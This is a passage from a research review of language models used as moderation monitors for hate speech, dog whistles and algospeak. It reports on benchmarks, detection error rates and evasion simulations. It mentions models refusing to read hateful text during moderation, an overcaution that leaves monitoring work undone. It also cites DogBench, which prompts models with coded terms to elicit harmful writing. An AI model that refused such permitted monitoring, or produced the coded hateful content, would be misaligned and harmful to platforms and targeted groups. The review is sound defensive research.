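| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26% | 10% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to their harmless texts. Those in Latent Hatred and Social Bias Frames often mention groups in connection with crime or conflict, whereas those in ToxiGen are typically plain statements, such as one about Muslim migration in the 19th century. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing only the group or topic. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. When Mixtral had to choose between "A: Yes" and "B: No", it flagged every Social Bias Frames post but missed 84% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen.

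In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four recent Chinese models, including versions of DeepSeek and GLM, on 421 HateCheck sentences. Each sentence had seven versions that differed only in the group mentioned. The models rarely flagged the harmless sentences, and changing the group made little difference.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use for themselves, still caused errors. GLM flagged 10% of the harmless texts about Black people, compared with at most 4% for any other group. Eight of the 13 texts it wrongly flagged in that group contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. MiniMax flagged 27 of 173 examples of counter-speech, which quotes hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations identified the quotation but still gave the quoted words as the reason for the flag, which is a failure of attribution.

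All four models also classified insults such as "You are human garbage" as hate speech, although HateCheck's definition covers only attacks on protected groups. This is a difference in definition, and many platforms would want to remove such insults under another rule.

Models still over-flag some subtler material. On *ParsHate*, GPT-5 caught more of the implicit hate than the trained models did, but it also flagged neutral metaphors as hateful. HateCheck's sentences are short and mostly blunt, so good results on them don't show how a model would handle a news report about a hate crime.

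A single model's sensitivity can also depend on which group a text is about. With a plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 75% of the hateful ToxiGen texts about Black people and flagged 10% of the harmless ones. For texts about Asian people, it caught 22% of the hateful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Each group had only 100 texts, but the gap in detection is too large to be due to chance.

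### Whether context and a written policy reduce both errors

A defender of LLM monitors could object that most of these tests withhold the conversation and written policy that a human moderator would have. They might argue that a model with both would miss less and also flag less. An experiment by Menini and colleagues gives this some support, since human annotators called fewer posts abusive once they could see the conversation. But according to Brook and Markov, when Menini and colleagues gave the conversation to a classifier, its performance fell.

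The results for language models support the first half of the claim better than the second:

| What the model received | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Background on the group (Gajewska and colleagues) | 58% → 25% | 2% → 3% |
| News headline (Crescenzi and colleagues) | 23% → 11% | not measured |
| Background on the post (Brook and Markov) | average of the two rates: 28% → 25% | |

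The improvement in the first result is worth the extra false alarms. If 2% of 10,000 posts were hateful, correct flags would rise from 84 to 150 and false ones from about 225 to about 300, so precision would improve from 27% to 33%. But ToxiGen's harmless texts are easy to classify, and the background might cause many more false alarms on posts like the one about groypers.

Crescenzi and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms because every text in their test was misogynistic. When their slang dictionary lists several meanings for a word, their system deliberately gives the model the offensive one. This could help the model understand an insult, but it could also cause false alarms by making an innocent use of the word look like an insult.

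Wang and Song tested the effect of a written policy by adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. Without it, the model Hy4 Preview had missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. For example, it flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" but dismissed the version about women as personal dislike. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, yet the gap shrank only to 6.7 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

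The definition had a clearer effect on sentences about immigrants, whom it doesn't list. Hy4 Preview stopped flagging 13 hateful sentences it had flagged before, and its stated reason was that immigrants were not among the protected groups. HateCheck counts these as misses, but the model was following the policy it had been given. Wang and Song don't report how the definition affected false alarms. The closest evidence is Zhou's test on irony, in which telling models to judge what the writer meant reduced errors on harmful statements, but the models still flagged harmless ones about as often as before.

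## Dog whistles that are already documented

Language models have often learned what a documented dog whistle means but fail to apply that meaning unless prompted to look for a hidden one. They do better when the prompt also includes the meaning. The model must still distinguish coded uses from innocent ones, and for many documented terms the innocent use is probably more common.

### One sentence for two audiences

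In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness, idealism and faith of the American people. Saul (2018) explains in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* that most listeners heard ordinary political filler, while fundamentalist Christians recognised a favourite phrase for the power of Christ. Bush needed votes from both groups, and an openly fundamentalist message would have put many people off.

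A dog whistle depends on knowledge that only part of the audience has. It may draw on a phrase from church, a stereotype or a simple cipher. Oxford University Press' *Dogwhistles* (2024) gives the example of "88", which neo-Nazis use for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. On a sweatshirt, "88" could also be a graduation year.

The speaker must also be able to deny the second meaning. The linguist McCready (2020) illustrates this with two conversations in *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology*. Someone who calls Angela Merkel a "kraut" can't sensibly add that they have nothing against Germans, because contempt is part of the word's meaning. Someone who says a person is "on welfare" can sensibly deny having anything against social programmes, even if the denial is untrue. A monitor can therefore treat a slur by itself as evidence of hostility, unless the writer is quoting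 or reclaiming it, but it can't treat a dog whistle the same way.

### Hidden messages and hidden effects

Saul calls "wonder-working power" an overt dog whistle because insiders know they are receiving a message. A covert dog whistle affects people who don't notice it. It leads them to apply attitudes they already hold to a question where those attitudes would otherwise have mattered little.

Saul describes an experiment in which Hurwitz and Peffley asked people whether they would rather spend money on new prisons or on antipoverty programmes. One group read about prisons for "violent criminals" and the other about prisons for "violent inner city criminals". In the first group, racial attitudes were unrelated to the answers. In the second, people who held negative stereotypes of Black people and thought the justice system was racially fair were more likely to favour prisons, while people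 with the opposite views were more likely to oppose them.

Covert dog whistles become much less effective when people notice them. A 1988 campaign advertisement for George H. W. Bush showed a photograph of Willie Horton, a Black man who had committed a rape and a stabbing while on leave from prison, but never mentioned race. Racially resentful voters were more likely to favour Bush the more they saw of the advertisement, but this link began to weaken after the civil rights campaigner Jesse Jackson called it racist.

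For an overt dog whistle, a monitor mainly needs something like a codebook. A covert one is harder because, Saul argues, it conveys no particular claim to decode. The monitor would need experimental evidence of how a phrase affects readers, since the text alone doesn't show this. Even with that evidence, it couldn't reasonably flag every such phrase. In another study that Saul describes, a campaign advertisement about wasteful government spending strengthened the link between racial resentment and voters' choice of candidate, even when its pictures had nothing to do with race. Flagging that language would mean flagging much of the normal debate about public budgets.

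People also pass on dog whistles without meaning to. Television reporters replayed the Horton advertisement in stories about crime and negative campaigning, which spread it far beyond its original audience. If a policy forbids only deliberate dog whistles, the monitor has to judge intent, which may not be clear from the words.

### What a choice of words reveals about the speaker

Henderson and McCready (2018), in *How dogwhistles work*, ask what kind of meaning a dog whistle has and how some listeners work it out. Their answer, which McCready sets out in the 2020 slides, starts from the speaker's persona, the social identity a person presents to others. An identifying dog whistle signals only the persona, while an enriching dog whistle also adds to the message for listeners who recognise the persona.

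In 2016, for example, the US presidential candidate Jill Stein criticised agencies tied to "big pharma". She said she thought vaccines worked, but people accused her of opposing them because the phrase is common among vaccine opponents, which makes it an identifying dog whistle. When the congressman Paul Ryan spoke of men not working "in our inner cities", some listeners took him to mean Black neighbourhoods, so that phrase is an enriching dog whistle.

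McCready describes the listener's reasoning with Bayes' rule, where p is a persona and m is a message:

P(p | m) ∝ P(p) × P(m | p)

How likely a speaker is to have a persona, given their message, depends on how likely it was beforehand and on how often people with that persona say such things compared with everyone else. Suppose 10% of the people in a health forum oppose vaccines, and they write "big pharma" in 20% of their comments, while everyone else writes it in 2%. For a listener who knows this, the phrase raises the probability that a writer opposes vaccines from 10% to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.018), or about 53%. A listener who thinks everybody uses the phrase equally often would still put the probability at 10%. Even the informed listener would be wrong almost half the time if they treated the phrase as proof.

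Speakers choose words for their effect on the whole audience. In a simplified version of McCready's calculation, 40 of 100 listeners like a persona and 60 dislike it. Each listener who recognises the persona adds a point if they like it and subtracts one if they dislike it. An open statement, which everyone recognises, scores 40 − 60 = −20. A dog whistle that only the 40 who like the persona recognise scores 40. If 50 of the others learn the code, the score falls to −10, and the speaker has a reason to find a new code.

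Saul and McCready disagree about whether Grice's account can explain dog whistles. One example is Bush's stated opposition to the 1857 *Dred Scott* decision, which held that no Black person could be a US citizen. Saul suggests that, since everyone opposes that decision, a hearer might conclude that Bush must really mean that he opposes abortion, because anti-abortion campaigners often bring up the case. McCready objects that this gets the two audiences the wrong way round. People outside the movement find the remark odd but don't infer that he opposes abortion, while people inside it see the relevance straight away and have nothing to work out.

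A monitor that can't recognize either code might still examine the remark about *Dred Scott* more closely because it is odd, but nothing in "wonder-working power" would prompt a closer look.

The exact wording of a dog whistle matters too. Khoo (2017), in *Code words in political discourse*, argues that a term such as "inner city" doesn't encode a hidden meaning. As McCready summarises this view, listeners who believe that inner-city neighbourhoods are Black neighbourhoods apply what they hear to Black people. McCready replies that "downtown neighborhoods" should then work equally well as a dog whistle, but doesn't. A monitor that paraphrases posts before judging them could therefore remove the dog whistle.

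On Henderson and McCready's account, a monitor needs data on which groups use a phrase and how much more often they use it than other people do. The writer's earlier posts would also help, because they change the prior probability that the writer has the persona associated with the phrase. Labeling an identifying dog whistle with an implied statement works poorly, because the phrase may convey nothing more than "I am one of you".

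### The first large glossary

Mendelsohn and colleagues collected 340 English dog whistles, mostly from the United States, and more than 1,000 variant forms. They drew on academic work, news coverage, blogs and public wikis. Each entry gives the hidden meaning, the persona the term signals and at least one real example with its context. The researchers were outsiders to nearly all the groups that use these terms, and members of those groups have little incentive to confirm what the terms mean.

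In 2023, they used the glossary to test GPT-3, which is now several generations old. They asked it for the meaning of 480 terms and variants, using 12 prompts for each. Some prompts defined "dog whistle", and some asked what a term "secretly" means. The table shows how often GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning.

| | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| Definition of a dog whistle | 43.7% | 54.3% |

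GPT-3 gave the right meaning at least once for 80% of the dog whistles, but often only when the prompt hinted at a hidden meaning. It was right in 56% of its answers about terms from politics and other offline settings, but in only 29% of those about internet slang. It did worst on transphobic terms. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that its training data may have contained less text from transphobic communities, and that many of these terms were recent or were emojis.

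Every term in this test was a dog whistle, so the results don't show how often the hints would have led GPT-3 to invent hidden meanings for ordinary words. GPT-4 did invent an explanation in a small trial, where it recognised white supremacy in a post containing "did you see Kyle?" but missed the pun on "Sieg Heil".

Mendelsohn and colleagues also tested Perspective API, a widely used tool that scores how toxic a text is. They made 7,665 sentences by filling the gaps in 237 hateful templates from HateCheck with ordinary group names, slurs or dog whistles. On average, the sentences with dog whistles scored lower than those with group names or slurs.

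The low scores are a problem for a platform that wants to remove coded hatred, but they may be partly correct by the tool's own standard. Perspective API estimates the probability that a reader would perceive a text as toxic, and a reader who doesn't know the code may see only a complaint about bankers. The tool also used a smaller kind of model than the LLMs many monitors now use.

LLMs can also read coded words literally. *ToxiFrench* (2025), a study of French toxicity detection, gives the example of a comment that something is "no more expensive than teachers and Swedes". In some French online communities, "Suédois" (Swedes) is a sarcastic code for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent, but GPT-4o-mini explained the comment as a comparison of prices. The study notes that a human annotator who didn't know the code would probably make the same mistake.

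### Detecting a dog whistle without understanding it

In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) tested models on 100 whole sentences. Fifty contained a dog whistle, 25 used a word from the glossary innocently and 25 contained no word from it. The models had to say whether a dog whistle was present, identify it and define it.

For comparison, 62 crowd workers answered the same questions. The table gives accuracy on all the sentences and, in brackets, an estimate from accuracy and F1 of how many of the 50 coded sentences each got right.

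| | Crowd workers | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, with examples | Gemini, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is one present? | 66.8% (31) | 85.0% (45) | 86.6% (46) | 86.7% (50) |
| Which words? | 49.0% (13) | 59.8% (19) | 71.1% (31) | 75.5% (39) |
| What does it mean? | 47.3% (11) | 54.6% (13) | 67.0% (27) | 73.5% (37) |

Accuracy understates the decline because it also counts sentences without a dog whistle, for which a model only has to answer "no". Without examples, GPT-4 flagged about 45 of the 50 coded sentences but correctly defined the dog whistle in only about 13. Kruk and colleagues report that models often picked out other provocative words in the sentence. A moderator who relied on such a monitor's explanation might reject a correct flag because it was explained badly.

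Gemini, which did best, flagged nearly all the coded sentences, but it also flagged about 13 of the 50 others. The published results don't show which ones. If they were all among the 25 sentences that used a glossary word innocently, Gemini wrongly flagged about half of those.

The models did better than the crowd workers, even though the workers could choose terms and definitions from lists. But the workers weren't specialists, and many had probably never seen the codes. The result therefore shows only that a model may know more dog whistles than a typical member of the public, not how it compares with a moderator whose job is to follow extremist groups.

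### Telling two senses of "cosmopolitan" apart

Word-sense disambiguation means working out which of a word's meanings applies in a particular sentence. For "cosmopolitan", a monitor might have to compare these sentences:

- "The harbour district is the most cosmopolitan part of the city."
- "The cosmopolitans who own the banks have never been loyal to this country."
- "When he says 'cosmopolitan', he means Jews, and his audience knows it."

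A keyword search would flag all three sentences. The first uses the word's ordinary meaning. The second fits the coded meaning, because it combines the word with old antisemitic claims about banks and disloyalty. The third mentions the coded meaning to expose it, so knowing the code isn't enough to judge the sentence.

Kruk and colleagues gave models a dog whistle, its coded meaning and about ten sentences containing the term, and asked which sentences used it as a dog whistle. They repeated the question and kept only answers that stayed the same. When GPT-4 had to give the same answer three times, 95.7% of the sentences it labelled as coded were coded, but this requirement also made it miss more coded sentences.

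The researchers then applied the method to 100,000 passages from Reddit and the US Congressional Record that contained glossary terms. They kept the 16,550 passages, about one in six, that GPT-4 consistently labelled as coded. About 80% of this dataset, called Silent Signals, came from Reddit. Some of the excluded passages must have been dog whistles that GPT-4 missed or judged inconsistently, but the low proportion suggests that a simple keyword search would raise many false alarms, even on the controversial Reddit forums that the researchers chose.

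When the researchers checked 400 of the selected passages by hand, precision was 85.3%, about ten points lower than in the test. Some errors were dog whistles with a different meaning than the glossary gives. For example, the glossary lists "terrorist" as an anti-Muslim dog whistle, but some Reddit users applied the word to liberals. Counting such cases as correct raises precision to 89.4%.

Most of the remaining errors were misattributions. In 2001, Representative Cynthia McKinney told Congress that people in the Muslim world feared the US would turn its campaign against terrorism into a war against Islam. GPT-4 labelled the passage a dog whistle, although McKinney was drawing attention to the association between Muslims and terrorism rather than promoting it.

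Gemini's interface blocked some answers about sentences with words such as "terrorists" and "groomers", even after the researchers had turned down its safety settings, and Mixtral sometimes refused to answer. An operator has to plan for refusals, because a monitor that refuses to read hateful text will fail most often on the posts that are most important to catch.

### What models write when a prompt contains a dog whistle

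A model can have information about a coded term and still not use it. *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses a closely related question with DogBench, a benchmark that measures what models write rather than what they detect. It combines 50 prompt templates with 223 terms from the Mendelsohn glossary, for a total of 11,150 prompts. A typical template asks for an editorial supporting the term, a joke about it or a short story. For comparison, the researchers put openly toxic terms into the same templates.

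Across ten models, the output was harmful for 16.70% of the dog-whistle prompts and 3.83% of the openly toxic ones. Jokes and other humorous texts had the highest rate for dog whistles, at 21.5%. Liu and colleagues also compared two pairs of models that differ mainly in size:

| Share of harmful outputs | Dog-whistle prompts | Openly toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.8% | 4.4% |
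| Qwen 2.5 32B | 15.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 16.0% | 3.7% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may understand the hidden meanings better and, because their safety training doesn't cover such cases, write more text that fits them. They didn't test whether the larger models knew more of the codes. The difference between the Qwen models is also small enough to be due to chance, and two pairs are too few to establish a general effect of size.

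The researchers may have scored only about 36 of the benchmark's 223 terms per template. For the template that asks the model to explain a term's implicit meaning, the published rates are all 0%, 2.78% or 5.56%, which are zero, one and two out of 36. If all 223 terms had been scored, a single harmful answer would have produced a rate of about 0.4%.

The fourfold difference between dog-whistle and openly toxic prompts depends heavily on the scoring. For dog-whistle prompts, an LLM judge counted an output as harmful if it was openly hostile or if it endorsed something harmful when read with the hidden meaning in mind. The scoring for openly toxic prompts had no separate category for implied harm. For example, only about 0.3% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs for dog-whistle prompts were openly hostile, and nearly all the others that counted as harmful were in the implied category.

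DogBench's terms include "school choice", "cut taxes" and "religious freedom", which many people support for reasons unrelated to any hidden meaning. If a model writes the requested editorial in favour of lower taxes, a judge that has just read the coded meaning may count an ordinary political argument as harmful. The published results don't show how much of the 16.70% comes from such terms.

The prompts that asked for a term's implicit meaning rarely led to harmful text. Six of the ten models produced none, although the same models often produced harmful text when asked to support or joke about a term. These models may be able to explain a code but not use that information when writing an editorial. But the judge scored only whether the explanations were harmful, not whether they were correct, so some models may not have been able to explain the codes. To distinguish these possibilities,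 researchers would have to ask each model what the terms mean, then compare what it writes about the terms it explains correctly with what it writes about the rest.

### A monitor that is told what to look for

DogBench's judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is an example of a monitor with good instructions. Liu and colleagues write that it received the original prompt, the model's output and criteria for implied harm. Its instructions also call for the dog whistle and its hidden meaning. Its scores agreed with people's on 92.6% of a random sample of 500 outputs. GPT-5 reached 88.4% on a sample of outputs.

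This is encouraging because the judge had to tell endorsement from criticism, explanation and refusal. However, 92.6% agreement on 500 outputs leaves 37 disagreements. If the sample was typical of outputs for dog-whistle prompts, only about 84 would have been harmful, so 37 errors could matter a lot. The paper doesn't report how many were missed harm and how many were false alarms.

Results from all three projects suggest that operators should give a monitor the relevant glossary entry instead of relying on its memory. GPT-3 gave the correct meaning far more often when the prompt hinted that a term had a coded one. GPT-4 could often separate coded from innocent uses once it had the definition, although it was poor at supplying definitions itself. Software could search each post for glossary terms and add the matching entries to the monitor's prompt.

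The drawback is that the monitor would then receive a hostile interpretation with every innocent use of a listed term. Silent Signals gives a rough idea of how often false positives might occur. If 10.6% of its 16,550 passages are errors, GPT-4 wrongly selected about 1,750. The term wasn't a dog whistle in at most about 85,000 of the 100,000 passages, so the false-positive rate was at least about 2%. A rate of 2% would be low, but Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that the innocent meanings of most glossary terms may be more common than the coded ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comments containing a listed term on a general news site are coded. At a 2% false-positive rate, a monitor that caught all 100 would also flag about 200 innocent comments, so only about a third of its flags would be right.

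A useful glossary entry would therefore describe innocent uses as well as the coded one, and include examples of people quoting or criticising the term. It should also say which groups use the code, since that is central to the inference in Henderson and McCready's account. Even so, an entry may lead the monitor to the wrong meaning. A monitor whose glossary lists "terrorist" only as an anti-Muslim code could fail to flag a post that uses it against liberals, because the post has nothing to do with Muslims.

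## New codes and codes that change to avoid detection

Language models learn codes from existing text, and people who want to avoid moderation keep inventing new ones. Current models can often work out what a new word means from a sentence that uses it. Finding new dog whistles among millions of posts is much harder. The methods researchers have tested on ordinary social media either miss almost all of them or also return thousands of innocent words.

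### From first use to filter

In February 2020, white men pursued Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man who was out running in Georgia, and one of them shot him dead. Some racists then began to use "jogger" as a code for Black people. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the newer dog whistles that automatic methods have trouble finding. A model trained before the shooting could not have learned this meaning. The glossary by Mendelsohn and colleagues includes the term, so a model trained on text from 2023 or later may have seen its meaning explained.

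What a monitor can know about a code depends on how far the code has spread:

| Stage | What people have written | What a monitor trained on that text can know |
|---|---|---|
| A group coins the code | A few posts use it and none explain it | Almost nothing |
| It spreads within the group | Many posts use it, but few explain it | Which words and topics it appears with |
| Outsiders notice it | Articles and glossaries explain it | Its meaning |
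| Platforms filter it | Explanations multiply while the group uses it less | Its meaning, though this is less useful now |
| The group replaces it | A few posts use the new code | Almost nothing about the new code |
| Or it becomes mainstream | Reporters, critics and comedians use it too | Its meaning, but each use is weaker evidence of hostility |

*Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how users alter terms that platforms ban. Some users also communicate through images and sounds, which a text-only monitor can't detect. Publicity can have a similar effect to a ban, since in McCready's calculation a dog whistle stops benefiting the speaker once enough outsiders recognise it.

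### Words newer than the model

A model's training data end at a cutoff date, usually some months before its release. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, came out in July 2026 with data up to February. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) tested how much the cutoff matters by dating new Korean words and asking 21 models to define them. The table gives the average scores of the 13 commercial models.

| Task | Words from before the cutoff | Words from after the cutoff |
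|---|---|---|
| Define the word | 35% | 11% |
| Define it after seeing it in one sentence | 52% | 31% |
| Choose which of four words fits a gap in a sentence | 91% | 83% |

One sentence helps a lot, but the models still cannot define about two thirds of the newer words. The high scores in the last row show that a model can recognise where a word belongs without being able to explain it.

A model may not know a word even if the word appeared before its training cutoff. GPT-5.6 Sol defined 69% of the words the researchers collected from the web for 2020 but only 42% of those for 2025, although its training data covered all of that year. People need time to write about a new word. In the researchers' own text collection, words up to a year old typically appeared in six documents, while words at least five years old appeared in 14.

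*KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,785 words that Korean newspapers had begun using since 2020. Most of the models were released after most of the words appeared, but average scores on most tasks were only 30 to 50 out of 100. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the words are rare. A code used only within a small group is also rare, so a model may not know it even years after it appears.

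Both studies tested ordinary new vocabulary, which people coin to be understood. Kim and colleagues also excluded old words with new meanings. An unfamiliar word is at least evidence that the monitor lacks its meaning, but "jogger" looks like an ordinary word even when it is used as a code. Many dog whistles are old words with new meanings, so they are probably harder to decode than these results suggest.

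*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) examined whether changes in language make hate speech harder to detect. The researchers gave 20 models Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 76% for those from 2017 to 60% for those from 2022, and most other models' scores also fell. The researchers argue that models rely on older associations and miss newer ones, such as the use of "gammon", a kind of ham, as a political insult.

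Most of GPT-4o's decline probably has a simpler cause. F1 falls when hateful posts become rarer, even if a model's error rates stay the same. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, apparently labelled every post harmless, and its F1 on harmless posts therefore shows what share of the posts were harmless:

harmless share = F1 / (2 − F1)

This gives a non-hateful share of 0.671 / 1.329 ≈ 50% for 2017 and 0.828 / 1.172 ≈ 71% for 2022, so the hateful share fell from about half to about 29%. With those shares, GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 81% of the hateful posts in both years, while its false-positive rate rose from about 31% to 36%. The toxicity tool Perspective API caught about a third of the hateful posts in both years. For these two systems, the results don't show that newer hate speech was harder to catch.

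The study's other experiment gives better evidence that new words affect a model's verdict. It used 341 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they used a new word or an older one with the same meaning. GPT-4o changed its verdict in 9.4% of the pairs, and six of the 20 models did so in more than 10%. These figures don't show which of the two verdicts was wrong.

### Algospeak

Algospeak is wording that people alter to avoid automated moderation. *Stronger Together* (2025) gives the examples "unalive" for "kill" or "dead" and "seggs" for "sex". A dog whistle is meant for an in-group, but people who use algospeak usually want every human reader to understand it and only the software to miss it.

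Much coded language is harmless. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023), in *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, interviewed 19 TikTok creators, who used spellings such as "lebean" for "lesbian" to avoid moderation they considered unjustified while still letting their audience find the videos. They complained that moderation ignored context, was random and inaccurate, and was biased against marginalised communities. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) describes a similar response among Black creators, some of whom lose income when the platform suppresses their videos.

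Creators also have to guess what the software blocks, because platforms decide this internally, according to the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024). Zhao's *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* studied the captions of more than 200,000 film-summary videos from 96 YouTube channels, most of them also prominent on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Zhao describes the altered words as a response to moderation as creators perceive it, so some creators may alter words that no filter would have blocked.

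An altered spelling is therefore weak evidence that a post breaks a rule. A monitor that treated it as strong evidence would flag many of the people whom moderation already treats badly. It is better for the monitor to work out the intended word and judge the post as if the writer had spelled that word normally.

In Chinese, writers can replace characters with others that sound similar. One popular phrase consists of the characters for "rain", "woman", "no" and "melon", which together sound roughly like "none of your business". Writers can also use numbers, such as "886", which sounds like "bye-bye". Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *CNeo-Bench*, asked 18 models to define 4,759 new Chinese expressions of various kinds. The best, Kimi-K2.5, correctly defined 71% of the expressions that replace characters with similar-sounding ones. GPT-5.1 defined 49% of them and the small model Qwen3-8B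 defined 18%.

The models sometimes explained an expression correctly but gave a paraphrase when asked for the original phrase. This is harmless if the monitor judges the meaning itself, but it could cause errors in a system that restores the original wording and passes it to a keyword filter, because the filter needs the exact words.

The researchers removed harmful expressions from the collection and ran the models without step-by-step reasoning, so the scores don't directly show how well a Chinese platform could detect coded abuse. The collection also has no category for emoji, although people use them as codes. None of the systems that Sasse and colleagues tested found any emoji dog whistles, such as the milk emoji that white supremacists use. Sasse and colleagues attribute this to the way models split text into units, which works badly for emoji, especially in models with a smaller vocabulary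 of units.

### Using known codes to find unknown ones

A platform that already knows some of a group's codes can look for others in similar posts. This idea comes from euphemism detection, in which software uses a few known euphemisms to find others in a collection of texts.

The older method, Word2Vec, represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, so the software can list the words whose numbers are closest to those of each known euphemism. The other method hides a known euphemism and has a language model predict what could fill the gap. If "passed away" is hidden in "My grandfather passed away last spring", the model might predict "departed", but "retired" and "moved" fit just as well. Both methods find words used in similar contexts, which don't necessarily mean the same thing.

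Sasse and colleagues built a test called FETCH to find out whether such methods can discover dog whistles. A system receives a large collection of posts and a fifth of the dog whistles known to occur in it. It has to find the remaining four fifths. The researchers used three collections:

- Reddit: about 16,000 posts from the Silent Signals dataset, every one of which GPT-4 had labelled as containing a dog whistle.
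- Gab: about 300,000 posts from a far-right platform where coded hatred is common.
- Twitter: seven million tweets, of which one million contain a term from the glossary.

One tweet in seven in the Twitter collection contains a listed term, presumably a far higher share than on the live platform, even though the collection is supposed to be realistic.

The researchers also built their own system, EarShot, which works in three steps:

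1. It converts every post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It takes the posts that contain a known dog whistle and finds the posts most similar to them.
3. It extracts possible dog whistles from those similar posts.

The last step has two versions. In the direct version, an LLM reads each post and lists any dog whistles in it. In the filter version, a hate speech classifier or an LLM first discards posts that seem harmless, and simple software then picks out the most prominent words from the rest.

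The researchers score the systems with F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall, because every wrong suggestion costs a reviewer time:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Recall here is the share of withheld dog whistles that a system finds. The last two columns below are rough estimates based on the published precision and recall.

| System | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Dog whistles found | Terms to check |
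|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit: Word2Vec | 5.5% | 8.4% | 5.9% | 20 of 238 | 360 |
| Reddit: EarShot, direct | 20.3% | 56.3% | 23.3% | 134 of 238 | 660 |
| Gab: Word2Vec | 1.6% | 4.1% | 1.9% | 10 of 243 | 610 |
| Gab: EarShot, filter | 14.8% | 1.6% | 5.7% | 4 of 243 | 27 |
| Twitter: Word2Vec | 3.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 2 of 136 | 70 |
| Twitter: EarShot, filter | 10.0% | 1.5% | 4.6% | 2 of 136 | 20 |
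| Twitter: EarShot, direct | 0.9% | 60.3% | 1.2% | 82 of 136 | 8,700 |

Word2Vec was the best of the existing methods on all three platforms, while the gap-filling methods scored at most about 2%. The paper's summary reports that existing methods stayed below 5% everywhere and that EarShot improved on them by 2 to 20 points. But its detailed results show that Word2Vec reached 5.9% on Reddit and that EarShot's gains ranged from about 2 to 17 points.

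On Gab and Twitter, EarShot scored higher mainly because it suggested fewer wrong terms. Its best version found two of the 136 withheld dog whistles on Twitter, the same number as Word2Vec, and fewer than Word2Vec on Gab. Reddit, where every post contained a dog whistle, was the only platform where its best version also found many more dog whistles than Word2Vec.

### What the scores mean for a moderator

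Suppose a moderator needs five minutes to look up a suggested term and read some posts that use it. Checking EarShot's short Twitter list would take under two hours, and the moderator would find two dog whistles and miss 134. Checking the direct version's long list would take about 725 hours, and the moderator would find 82, or one every nine hours or so. On Reddit, the direct version would take about 25 minutes per dog whistle, but only because somebody had already collected posts full of them.

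Sorting the coded uses of each confirmed term from the innocent ones would take further time.

These scores may overstate or understate how well LLMs find new codes. All the withheld dog whistles came from published lists, so the LLMs may have seen some of them during training. But a real dog whistle that wasn't on the list counted as a mistake. The researchers found some of these when they read the LLMs' suggestions, such as "Wakanda", the fictional African country in *Black Panther*, which some Gab users wrote when insulting Black people. They also counted "oligarchy" as an antisemitic dog whistle because of a post about the "deep state". That example is weaker, since many people complain about oligarchs without thinking of Jews.

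EarShot's LLMs were also small open models, the newest from 2024. A stronger model would probably produce a shorter and more accurate list. It might still miss phrases such as "Federal Reserve", which EarShot missed because people mostly use them innocently. EarShot also tended to return older, better-known terms instead of recent ones like "jogger", although finding recent codes is the main reason to have such a system.

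Sasse and colleagues briefly mention a different approach from researchers in Sweden, who look for dog whistles by finding changes in a word's meaning over time or differences in its meaning between communities. Software can, for example, train one Word2Vec model on posts from 2015 and another on posts from 2020, then compare a word's neighbours in the two. The neighbours of "culture enricher", a code word of the Swedish far right, might change from words about music and food to words about crime and immigration.

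This method doesn't need a list of known codes, but it does need many examples of the word from each period, so it can work only after a code has spread. Words also change for innocent reasons, as "corona" did when it acquired very different neighbours in 2020. A moderator would still have to look at the words whose meaning changed and sort the codes from the ordinary changes.

### Simulating how codes develop

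Some researchers have tried to study evasion before it happens by simulating it with language models. In *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (2024), some agents try to discuss a restricted subject while another enforces the rules. Over repeated rounds, the agents discussing the subject moved towards more indirect wording, in ways that differed across the three scenarios tested. *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (2025) has agents reflect on earlier conversations and plan the next one. It treats avoiding the rules and getting the message across as separate goals, since wording that achieves one may fail at the other.

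A platform could use such simulations to test a monitor on wording it has never seen, but the simulated codes may not resemble those people invent. Kim and colleagues put four agents in imitations of online communities where real Korean words had emerged, and compared the words the agents agreed on with the real ones. The agents formed their word in the same way as people in only 48% of cases, and they used abbreviations about twice as often. These agents weren't trying to avoid moderation, and the test covered just 25 words. Even so, a monitor trained mainly on simulated codes could learn the habits of language models and still be poor at recognising codes that people invent.

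### Keeping a monitor up to date

The most direct remedy is to let the monitor search the web while it reads. Kim and colleagues tested this on 46 to 55 words per model, all newer than the model's training data:

| Share of words defined correctly | Word alone | With one sentence | With web search |
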